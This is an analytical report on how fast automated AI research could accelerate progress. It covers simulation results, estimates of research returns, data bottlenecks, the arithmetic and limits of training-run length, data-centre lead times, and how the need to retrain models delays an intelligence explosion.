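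Chan and colleagues calculate that with these values, and no limits on compute or data, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. They start with software doubling every 4.5 months and assume each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. The result depends on p, the effect of extra labour, as well as r. Their average for p is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with duplicated effort or limited compute. With Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3 and the same r, the ten-fold increase would take about six years.

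Chan and colleagues also warn that existing estimates of r may be too high for a company with fixed compute, since some software gains depend on growing compute. But the estimates could also be too low, because most leave out post-training, and a more capable AI may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### How much progress could fit into a year

To combine these uncertainties, Davidson and Houlden ran their simulation many times with different values for r, p, the distance to the ceiling and the initial speed-up (2 to 32). They report the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. With compute fixed, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

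| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That much progress could happen in one year even if software progress didn't accelerate further after full automation. If it stayed at the median initial speed-up of 8, a year would bring four years of AI progress. In the median case with a ceiling, the first year would bring slightly more than four.

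Fitting ten years of progress into one is much harder, because software would have to improve 20 times as fast as before on average. Davidson and Houlden think this could happen only if the ceiling on software were more than ten years of progress away and returns stayed favourable until software was close to it. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift.

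These results leave out the progress that would probably come from growing compute, as well as the feedback from AI that designs chips and builds factories. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent if AI improves both software and chip technology, and at about 90 percent if it also automates chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies to that result too, but the result still suggests that progress could accelerate again after software research had passed its peak.

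### A gradual start

The main simulation begins with a sudden jump in speed. In a second version, AI makes software progress 10 percent faster at first, and this boost grows to its full value of 2 to 32 times over five years. Progress can then keep accelerating up to full automation even if r is below 1, because AI takes over more of the work each year. Progress would be fastest near full automation, or later if r were still above 1 by then.

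This version gives a 59 percent chance of at least three years of progress in one year and a 32 percent chance of at least ten years. The chance of at least ten years is nearly twice as high as in the main simulation, which suggests that a gradual start may lead to a larger explosion.

This result is the opposite of what one would expect, because weaker AI systems find the easy improvements first, which leaves lower returns and a closer ceiling for the systems that follow. But since the gradual simulation starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the ceiling from 6–16 to 9–19 years of progress away.

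Starting with a higher r makes sense because the main version lowered r to account for progress before full automation. But the new values more than cancel that reduction. If software starts 14 years of progress from its ceiling and makes three years of progress, r falls from 1.7 to about 1.34. The main simulation starts with the same 11 years left but an r of 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden suspect that these more aggressive values explain the larger explosion, so the comparison doesn't show that a gradual start makes the explosion larger. To test that, they would have to simulate a sudden and a gradual start from the same date, with the same r and the same ceiling.

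### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The condition that r must be above 1 applies once AI does all of the research. For the period before that, Cunningham and colleagues ask when improvements in AI would be enough to keep accelerating progress without more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency)

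If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Gaining one point on this index takes about 17 percent more effective compute. They set the return to research at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and the inputs to research both tripled each year. The acceleration then sustains itself only if a one-point gain increases research output by at least about 15 percent.

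They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported a four-fold gain in productivity, which is equivalent to 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, research output would have had to increase about ten-fold over the same 16 points.

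Cunningham and colleagues think the four-fold gain is very likely an overestimate. Under Greenblatt's conversion, even a true four-fold gain in labour would have raised research output only 2.15-fold, or about 5 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency had grown ten-fold a year, as in Ho's best guess, and research inputs had still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed the threshold, though the 5 percent estimate still would not. So the conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself depends on which estimates one combines.

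In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper also argues that the gain in research per point has been growing. An average over the past two years would therefore understate the current gain.

If the loop began to sustain itself, it could soon stop doing so. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process need almost no compute, training would become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect them in work where results are easy to check. The speed of AI progress could then peak several times, with each peak ending when the part that AI was improving no longer limited overall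 progress.

They cite a METR experiment in which gains ran out this way. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but after a run had cost a few thousand dollars, further spending brought little improvement. Human contributors were still making progress at about $2,500 per 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of how soon the same would happen across a company's research.

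### Running out of human data

Much of what researchers count as software progress comes from better training data, and people made most of that data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this reliance on human-made data would slow the feedback loop but not stop it from accelerating.

Improving training data becomes harder once AI surpasses the best human experts. Until then, companies can filter out poor material, pay experts for demonstrations or build exercises from software that people have written. After that, AI has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes compute and time. Forethought still expects this to work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

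The other difficulty is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because they have learned from millions of explanations, discussions and programs by people who used it. If AI invented a replacement, nobody would have written about it yet. Models that need many examples to learn a new idea might do worse research with the new method than with the old one, until AI had produced enough training material or learned to need less of it.

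Forethought's main argument is that such obstacles would make every step harder by about the same proportion. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 10 and 8 months, and data problems made each take 50 percent longer, they would take 18, 15 and 12 months, with each step still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

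This argument holds only if the extra difficulty stays roughly constant. It might keep growing if each new method took AI further from anything people had written about. By the doubling rule, the difficulty would have to grow by about 13 percent with every doubling of software to cancel the acceleration if r = 2.5. At the median of r = 1.2, growth of 3.5 percent would be enough.

Critics expect a longer delay. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed points out that much of the knowledge needed for AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. Companies could record their experts at work, but he thinks that they would need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that many such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, says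 the number of suitable experts already limits how quickly it can produce good exercises.

Reed's argument is strongest for the period before full automation, when AI still has to learn these skills from people. Forethought agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay full automation. Once AI can do all of the research, an AI company can find out where its own systems fail and create training data for those weaknesses. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to delay the fastest progress than to prevent it, unless new methods keep getting harder for AI to learn.

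## How long training runs take

The doubling rule assumes that AI systems benefit from an improvement as soon as they find it. Some improvements do help immediately, but others help only after a company trains a new model from scratch. Such training has usually taken about three months for the largest models with known run lengths.

### The arithmetic of a run

The length of a training run follows from four numbers:

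duration = total operations / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Engineers estimate the total number of operations needed to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. They multiply by six because each token requires two operations per parameter to process it and four to work out how the parameter should change.

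Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, gives the figures needed to estimate how long its training run took. The underlying model uses 35 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which required about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Microsoft used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and ran them at just over 20 percent of that peak. Together they performed about 4.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations per second, so the run should have taken about 18 days. It took about 21 days, including 51 hours lost to failures, restarts and slow periods.

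Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Microsoft's 8,192 chips would have taken nearly four years to complete it. Finishing in 90 days at the same utilisation would have required about 130,000 of the same chips.

Utilisation is low partly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. It also depends on the model's design. Many recent models, including Microsoft's, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. This takes fewer operations but moves more data between chips. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that average utilisation in experiments with small models was 35.7 percent with one expert and 22.0 percent with 32.

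The design that needs the fewest operations may not finish training first, so a company in a hurry may choose a different design from one that wants to save compute. Microsoft AI tested a variant of its model with experts in every layer instead of every other layer, plus one expert that all tokens share. The variant needed about 3 percent fewer operations to reach the same quality but took about 22 percent longer. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports a similar result from a test on 64 chips, where the slowest run learned the most per operation.

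### Why developers don't train for longer

A year-long training run uses four times as much compute as a three-month run on the same chips. But chips and methods improve in the meantime, so a competitor who starts later can overtake a developer who started early. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula based on this trade-off for the longest run that makes sense.

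Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can spend a fixed amount on chips. If the run lasts L years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, then

effective compute is proportional to L × e<sup>−gL</sup>

Starting a training run of length L slightly earlier increases its training time by a fraction 1/L per unit of time added, but it also means using slightly worse chips and methods, which reduces the benefit at the rate g at which they improve. The two effects balance when L = 1/g, so the best run is shorter when the field improves faster.

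Sevilla and colleagues estimated a limit of 3.6 years on the length of a training run when they accounted only for improvements in chips. Including better methods reduced the limit to 1.2 years, and also including growing budgets reduced it to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer buys new chips during the run but can't change its methods, which gave a limit of 10.2 months.

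A later analysis by Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. At these rates, the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The table applies the same rates to a developer whose deadline is 18 months away. In the table, one month of training with today's chips and methods counts as 1.

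| Length of run | Start | Gain from better chips and methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Today | 1 | 18 |
| 12 months | In 6 months | 2.0 | 24 |
| 8.6 months | In 9.4 months | 3.0 | 26 |
| 6 months | In 12 months | 4.1 | 24 |
| 3 months | In 15 months | 5.7 | 17 |

A three-month run that starts in 15 months would achieve nearly as much as an 18-month run that starts today. Any run of 6 to 12 months comes close to the best result, so a developer loses little by choosing a run shorter than the limit. The limit is sensitive to the pace of software progress, and falls to 4.6 months with Ho's more recent best guess of ten-fold a year.

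*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique based on 95 past runs, disputes that developers reason this way. The average run used a type of chip that was already 2.54 years old. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually brings no better hardware, and a company can keep using its chips after the run ends. In a reply, an Epoch researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the downsides of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

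The formula therefore works better as an upper limit on run length than as a description of what companies do. The objections about hardware matter less than they did in 2022, because better methods now account for most of g. Even if chips didn't improve, methods that improve threefold a year would limit a sensible run to about 11 months.

Epoch AI also found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If that continued, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless companies add chips faster than before.

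### Why more chips don't always shorten a run

Using ten times as many chips makes a training run less than ten times faster, because utilisation falls as the developer spreads the work over more chips.

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and update the model. The next step can't begin until the update is finished, because it starts from the updated model. If a developer divides 30 trillion tokens into batches of 30 million, training takes a million steps. The chips would have to complete each step in 1.7 seconds to finish in 20 days, or in less than a tenth of a second to finish in one day.

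The developer could use the extra chips to process larger batches, and so take fewer steps. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the model should change, but once the estimate is good, more text adds little. Engineers call the point where this starts to matter the critical batch size. A common approximation is

steps needed = minimum × (1 + critical size / batch size)

text needed = minimum × (1 + batch size / critical size)

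At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text. If the developer doubles both the number of chips and the batch size, the number of steps falls by only a quarter, while the total computation rises by half. Even with unlimited chips, larger batches could cut the number of steps by at most half from its level at the critical batch size.

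The alternative is to keep the batch the same and give each chip a smaller part of it. Each chip then has less to calculate but still has to exchange results with the others. In Microsoft's cluster, groups of 64 chips communicate over very fast links, and a slower network connects the groups. Microsoft AI kept the traffic between experts inside each group. Even so, when it profiled an earlier version of the model on 4,096 chips, two of the three main bottlenecks were combining the updates from different groups and routing tokens to experts. The third was a slower method of calculation, which the company considered worth the slowdown because it made results exactly reproducible.

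More chips also mean more failures. If each chip failed once in five years, a run on 8,192 chips would stop about every five hours, and a run on 130,000 chips about every 20 minutes. Developers regularly save the model's state and keep spare chips ready, but each interruption still delays the run. Half of the training course in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) covers topics like these, including crashes, saving progress and automatic restarts.

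These limits are less severe for larger models, because each training step involves more calculation for the chips to share. Extra chips are therefore easier to use for training a larger model in the same time than for training the same model faster, and so far developers have mostly used them for larger models.

### How long recent runs took

Most of the run lengths below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. The figure for Microsoft's latest model, MAI-Base-2, comes from Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, which reports that pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips. The operation count for MAI-Base-2 assumes 20 percent utilisation, as for its predecessor.

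| Model | Published | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
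| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 21 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 38 | about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Runs became much longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 and took slightly less time. If run lengths had grown by 1.4 times a year from GPT-4 onwards, a run in early 2025 would have taken about 180 days. The growth Epoch AI measured may therefore have slowed well before the 8.6-month limit, although a handful of models is too few to be sure. A run's length also depends on how many chips the developer has. EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, used less than 1 percent of Grok 3's compute but took six weeks longer.

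The companies closest to automating their own research disclose the least about their training runs. Epoch AI's list, which ends in July 2025, includes no Anthropic model and no OpenAI model after GPT-4, so applying the three-month figure to these companies' current models is an assumption.

Published run lengths also mostly exclude the training that follows pretraining. Microsoft followed its 30 trillion tokens of pretraining with 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training", which puts more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. At the same pace, that would add two or three days.

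The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored highly. Microsoft used this method to train three specialist models, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into a single model. The reinforcement learning runs lasted thousands of steps, and the largest used 4,096 chips to generate attempts and 768 to update the model.

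Adding chips can shorten reinforcement learning even less than it can shorten pretraining, because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. If the slowest attempts in each step take ten minutes and every step waits for them, 5,000 steps take about five weeks, however many chips are used. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by starting new attempts before the last update is complete, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself. As AI systems take on tasks that last hours, reinforcement learning could take longer than pretraining.

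Developers publish even less about how long they test a model before letting their own staff use it. Some of this testing needn't add to the schedule. Microsoft AI, for instance, had testers try to provoke harmful behaviour throughout development.

### Time between releases

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) estimated that a leading training run took about three months and that frontier releases came one to two years apart. On those figures, pretraining took up only a small part of the release cycle, and most of the cycle went into finding improvements and preparing the next model.

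Releases have since become much more frequent. According to dates in *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China*, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about 125 days after GPT-5, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6. These intervals are about as long as a single large pretraining run, leaving no time for the later stages.

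Companies can release models this often by training several at once, or by improving an existing model without pretraining a new one. If Mythos Preview had its own three-month run, for example, Anthropic must have started it before releasing Opus 4.6. Companies rarely disclose which releases involved new pretraining, and version numbers don't reliably indicate it. OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the model wasn't just GPT-6 Astra with further training, despite the small change in version number.

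If a company starts a three-month run every month, it can release a model every month, but it has to split its chips between the runs, and each model will use pretraining methods that are at least three months old. Frequent releases therefore don't show that new pretraining methods reach users, or automated researchers, within two or three months.

### Building data centres

Besides the run itself, a company needs time to obtain the chips. Epoch AI calls this the lead time, and estimates that it grows by about a year with every ten-fold increase in the company's compute. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three, partly because it may need its own power plant. Spending $300 billion would require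 new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

Some companies build much faster. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI still expects lead times to slow the growth of compute. On recent trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but with longer lead times it would not have one until about 2035.

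The estimate applies to all of a company's compute, not to its largest training run. Epoch AI thinks companies could keep increasing training compute five-fold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. But construction already seems to limit the largest runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining partly to the time it takes to build data centres and partly to companies finding cheaper ways to improve models. Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* predict that no site will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Until then, a company that wants a much larger run will have to train for longer, connect several sites or use its chips more efficiently.

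Data centres take years to build, which limits how much compute a company has. But the company can train with a new method on the chips it already owns, so it only has to wait as long as a training run takes.

### Which improvements need a new run

Many improvements don't require training a new model. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools, better scaffolding code and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model runs faster and more copies fit on the same chips. Further fine-tuning takes some training, but starts from the existing model.

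Changes to a model's basic structure usually need new pretraining, because the parameters have adapted to the old structure. Better pretraining methods also need a new run. The AI company Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computation. A developer can't apply such a gain to a model that has already finished pretraining, but the next run would need much less computation to reach the same result. The developer could also use part of the gain to shorten that run instead of making the model more capable.

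| Improvement | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scaffolding | Change the software and test it |
| Quantisation and other ways to run models faster | Convert the existing model and test it |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Train the existing model further |
| Better data on particular subjects | Often add it in mid-training |
| Better data throughout pretraining | Pretrain a new model |
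| New structure or pretraining method | Pretrain a new model |

Some improvements to training data don't need a new pretraining run. For example, a company that finds better mathematics texts can add them in mid-training, which in Microsoft's case was about a ninth as long as pretraining. But a better way to filter the whole web helps most when it is used from the start of a new run.

A new base model also has to go through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing again, so the delay is longer than pretraining alone. Microsoft's model began reinforcement learning with no earlier examples of reasoning to copy. A company can reuse its tasks and scoring programs from one model to the next, which saves preparation, but each new model still needs time to train on them.

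## How retraining delays the effect of a discovery

Suppose that on January 1 a company's researchers find a pretraining method that produces models better at AI research. The company starts a large training run every 90 days, and each run takes 90 days, about as long as the largest runs with published lengths. The table shows each stage from the discovery until a model trained with the method begins to do research. The other durations are also assumptions, although five weeks of reinforcement learning matches the earlier example of 5,000 steps of ten minutes each.

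| Stage | Days | Finished | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the method at increasing scale | 21 | January 22 | More labour, up to a point |
| Waiting for the next run to start | 45 on average | March 8 | Starting runs more often, with fewer chips for each |
| Pretraining | 90 | June 6 | More efficient methods, more chips |
| Reinforcement learning | 35 | July 11 | Models that finish their attempts sooner |
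| Testing the new model | 14 | July 25 | More labour |

The method takes almost seven months to improve the company's research. Even if automated researchers did all the testing instantly, the other stages would still take 170 days. If the company deliberately waits before using new models for research, the delay is longer.

Research continues while a new model is trained, but with an older model. If software doubles every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume for the period before automation, then after 205 days the model in use lacks about two doublings' worth of discoveries. At eight times that pace, it lacks 18 doublings' worth.

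The delay slows acceleration more than it slows progress. If discoveries come at a steady pace, each one reaches the company's models 205 days late, but the models still improve as fast as the discoveries come in. For progress to accelerate, the improved models have to do the research, and they can't start until they finish training.

### One extra doubling

Davidson's rough research note on this problem (Forethought, March 2025) treats AI progress as a cycle of two steps, improving the software and then training a new model with it. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and the second takes three. If automation made the first step eight times as fast but didn't affect the second, the cycle would take 4.5 months instead of 15, a speedup of only 3.3 times. As with Amdahl's law, the step that doesn't speed up limits the gain. Doubling the speed of software work would double the pace of the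 whole cycle only if training time also halved.

With the same chips, a company can halve its training time by using a method that needs half as many operations to reach the same ability. But it could instead have used that gain to train a more capable model in the original time, so each halving of training time uses up one doubling of training efficiency.

Let N be the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. In terms of the earlier doubling rule,

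N = 1 / (p × (1 − 1/r))

When the company also has to shorten its training runs, it needs N + 1 doublings. Davidson roughly estimates that N is 5, but thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. With N = 5, the company needs six doublings, which make training 64 times as efficient. It uses a factor of 32 to train more capable models and the remaining factor of two to train them in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

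| N without retraining | With retraining | Extra doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 20 | 21 | 5% |

Retraining delays fast scenarios the most, proportionally, because it always adds one doubling of software to the number the company needs to double the pace of progress. If one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining would raise the requirement to two. At Davidson and Houlden's median values (r = 1.2 and p = 0.3), the company already needs 20 doublings (N = 20), so one more makes little difference.

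### If automation arrives suddenly

Davidson's note also compares two simple spreadsheet models. In both, a company has just trained an AI system that can automate all AI research, using 10<sup>29</sup> operations over 100 days. It then uses the same chips to improve that system. In the model without retraining, the company uses all the chips for research, and every new algorithm helps immediately. In the model with retraining, it uses half the chips for research and the other half to continue training the system with the latest methods.

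The system's research productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training. This total already includes 100 days of training with the old methods, so better methods take a while to make much difference. In Davidson's example, each operation is worth four times as much after 60 days, but the total has grown only 1.6-fold. After 100 days, it has grown 2.5-fold. Growth then speeds up because a better-trained system finds better algorithms, which make further training more valuable.

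The table gives the number of months until software would become infinitely good. Real software would reach a limit first, but this endpoint makes the models easy to compare.

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The bottom row is so fast partly because it starts faster than the top row. If research labour stayed at its initial level, the first doubling of software would take 0.5 months in the bottom row and 1.4 months in the top one.

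If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the process take at least three times as long in every row. By the N + 1 argument, it would take only about 1.2 times as long for N = 4.3 and 1.7 times as long for N = 1.5.

Davidson attributes the difference to how suddenly automation arrives. In the N + 1 argument, automation ramps up gradually and the company shortens its training runs as software progress speeds up, so a run that used to take 100 days takes about ten by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet starts with progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but with a run that has just taken 100 days. This fits a company that automates its research suddenly, before it has time to shorten its runs. With a first run of 30 days, the slowdown falls to a factor of between 2 and 2.5, which is closer to the theory.

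Part of the difference also comes from how the spreadsheet divides compute. Research gets all of the chips in one model and only half in the other, which by itself would make everything take twice as long. This split accounts for most or all of the slowdown after a 30-day run and a large part of it after a 100-day run. If final training runs take only a tenth of a company's research and development compute, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, research would lose much less compute to training. But with so little compute for training, the new training would take longer to outweigh the old.

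In another respect, the spreadsheet is optimistic, because it assumes the company never has to discard its earlier training. A new model structure usually requires restarting training. With half of its chips, the company would need 200 days to repeat the original run using the old methods, or 50 days using methods four times as efficient. The new model would begin to surpass the old one only after that. Ege Erdil has built a version of the spreadsheet in which each new model starts from scratch.

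Davidson concludes that if training runs still take about three months when AI research is fully automated, an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months. Such a fast explosion would be much more plausible if training runs had already shortened to a month or less, or if the company could improve its models substantially without retraining them.

### Will companies shorten their runs in time?

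Automation has been gradual so far, which favours the N + 1 argument over the spreadsheet. But training runs get shorter only if companies choose to shorten them.

Competition gives developers a reason to shorten their training runs. The formula from Sevilla and colleagues gives a longest sensible run of 8.6 months if methods improve threefold a year. If methods improved eight times as quickly, the limit would fall to about 40 days, or about 20 days using Ho's faster estimate of current software progress. A rival who started later could then overtake a developer who still trained for three months.

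Shortening runs from 90 days to 11 would use up three doublings of training efficiency, so the company would train its models with an eighth as much effective compute as it could have used in longer runs. If effective compute grows ten-fold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, that reduction equals about 11 months of progress. At the 50-fold growth implied by Epoch AI's recent estimates, it equals about six months. Retraining therefore still slows progress under a gradual ramp-up, but part of the slowdown comes earlier, because the company uses weaker models than it could have trained. This may delay full automation.

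Published data don't yet show companies shortening their largest training runs, as Grok 3's run was about as long as GPT-4's. The data on these runs stop in 2025, so companies may have begun to shorten them since then.

Even a gradual ramp-up could end too abruptly for companies to adapt. In Kwa's simple model of partial automation, labour uplift rises most steeply near the end. If that rise took only a few months, a company might still be in the middle of a training run planned for slower progress. Stopping the run early would produce a weaker model. The actual slowdown could therefore fall between the 20 percent estimated from the theory and the threefold increase calculated in the spreadsheet.

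### Why the larger simulation hardly changes

Davidson and Houlden added the N + 1 argument to their simulation for Forethought and ran it again. In this version, training time halves each time the pace of software progress doubles.

| Progress at the recent pace | Period | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 57% | 56% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 41% | 41% |
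| At least 10 years | One year | 19% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 14% | 12% |

Retraining barely changes these chances and, if anything, slightly raises them. Part of the difference is probably random variation, since the version without retraining gave 57 and 18 percent for one year in the main results and 56 and 17 percent here.

The effect is small partly because the simulation doesn't include the scenarios that retraining would slow most. Even with the most favourable values of r and p that Davidson and Houlden consider, N starts at about 2.3, so retraining requires at most 43 percent more doublings. In most simulations, N is much higher. It also rises as software approaches its ceiling, which makes the extra doubling matter less.

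The other reason is that retraining makes progress slow down more gradually. When discoveries come less often, the company can train for longer, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips uses twice as much compute, which partly makes up for the slower research. At r = 0.6, the pace of progress would halve after five doublings of software without retraining, but after six with it. If progress starts at eight times its old pace, with retraining it returns to its old pace after about 21 months instead of 18, and software doubles 18 times in that period instead of 15. Progress slows throughout the roughly 40 percent of simulations in which r starts below 1, and eventually in the others too.

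This makes sense as long as a longer run remains worthwhile. It could apply when progress is eight times as fast as before and runs take 11 days, because runs could then be much longer. But if runs already take as long as developers are willing to wait, slower progress can't make them much more useful.

Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up (2 to 32 times) accounts for the time it takes to train new models. But the formula behind one of their estimates has no term for training time, and they give no separate figure for how much training time reduces the speed-up. At their median estimate of an 8-fold speed-up, software doubles every 11 days from the start. If most of those improvements need a new training run and runs take three months, the company will make about eight doublings' worth of discoveries before it finishes the first run that includes any of them. The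 simulation therefore mainly tests how retraining affects progress once runs are already short, not what happens if they are still long when automation arrives.

### Research continues during a run

The N + 1 argument treats research and training as separate steps, but Davidson acknowledges that they overlap. While one model trains, researchers can look for improvements to use in the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly argue that research continues during a deliberate delay with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

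How far the model in use lags behind the latest discoveries depends on the pace of progress. Suppose software doubles every 11 days after full automation, N = 5, and every improvement starts to help with research 90 days after its discovery. For the first 90 days, the pace doesn't change, because the researchers are still using the original model. Over the next 90 days, it triples as the earlier discoveries come into use. If software had no ceiling, the pace would be about 22 times its starting level after 270 days. Without the delay, it would become infinite after about 12 weeks.

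| Share of progress that needs a new run | Time until the pace doubles |
|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks |
| Half | 12 weeks |
| All | 21 weeks |

The delay therefore postpones acceleration but does not prevent it, even if training runs never get shorter. Each new model adds more discoveries than the last one did, because a better model did the research. In this example, acceleration comes from these larger steps rather than from the shorter runs in Davidson's argument.

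Ord's argument about the feedback loop implies that progress can become very fast, but not infinite in a finite time while each loop takes 90 days. Chan and colleagues also think long training runs could limit the rate of progress, even if the gap in ability between one model and the next keeps growing.

### How short can a run become?

The N + 1 argument assumes that a company can halve the length of a training run each time efficiency doubles. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if the company can't spread training over enough chips.

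Whether an efficiency gain shortens training depends on where it comes from. If a new method lets a model learn as much from half the text, training takes half as many steps and half the time. If the method instead halves the calculation in each step, the number of steps stays the same, so each step must take half as long to halve the run. That is difficult when the chips already spend much of their time exchanging data. When Microsoft tested a different model design, the variant needed fewer operations but took longer. If halving a run took two doublings of efficiency, the company would need N + 2 doublings instead of N + 1. At N = 5, that is 40 percent more than N instead of 20 percent.

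Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of automated research usually ignore limits like these. Some calculations in training runs and experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. More compute lets a company run more of these sequences side by side, but shortening each sequence requires a technical advance, such as a faster chip.

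In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for using many of them at once. If that technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, the usual predictions of acceleration still hold. If it improves more slowly than inputs grow but faster than the field's overall technology, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies to AI.

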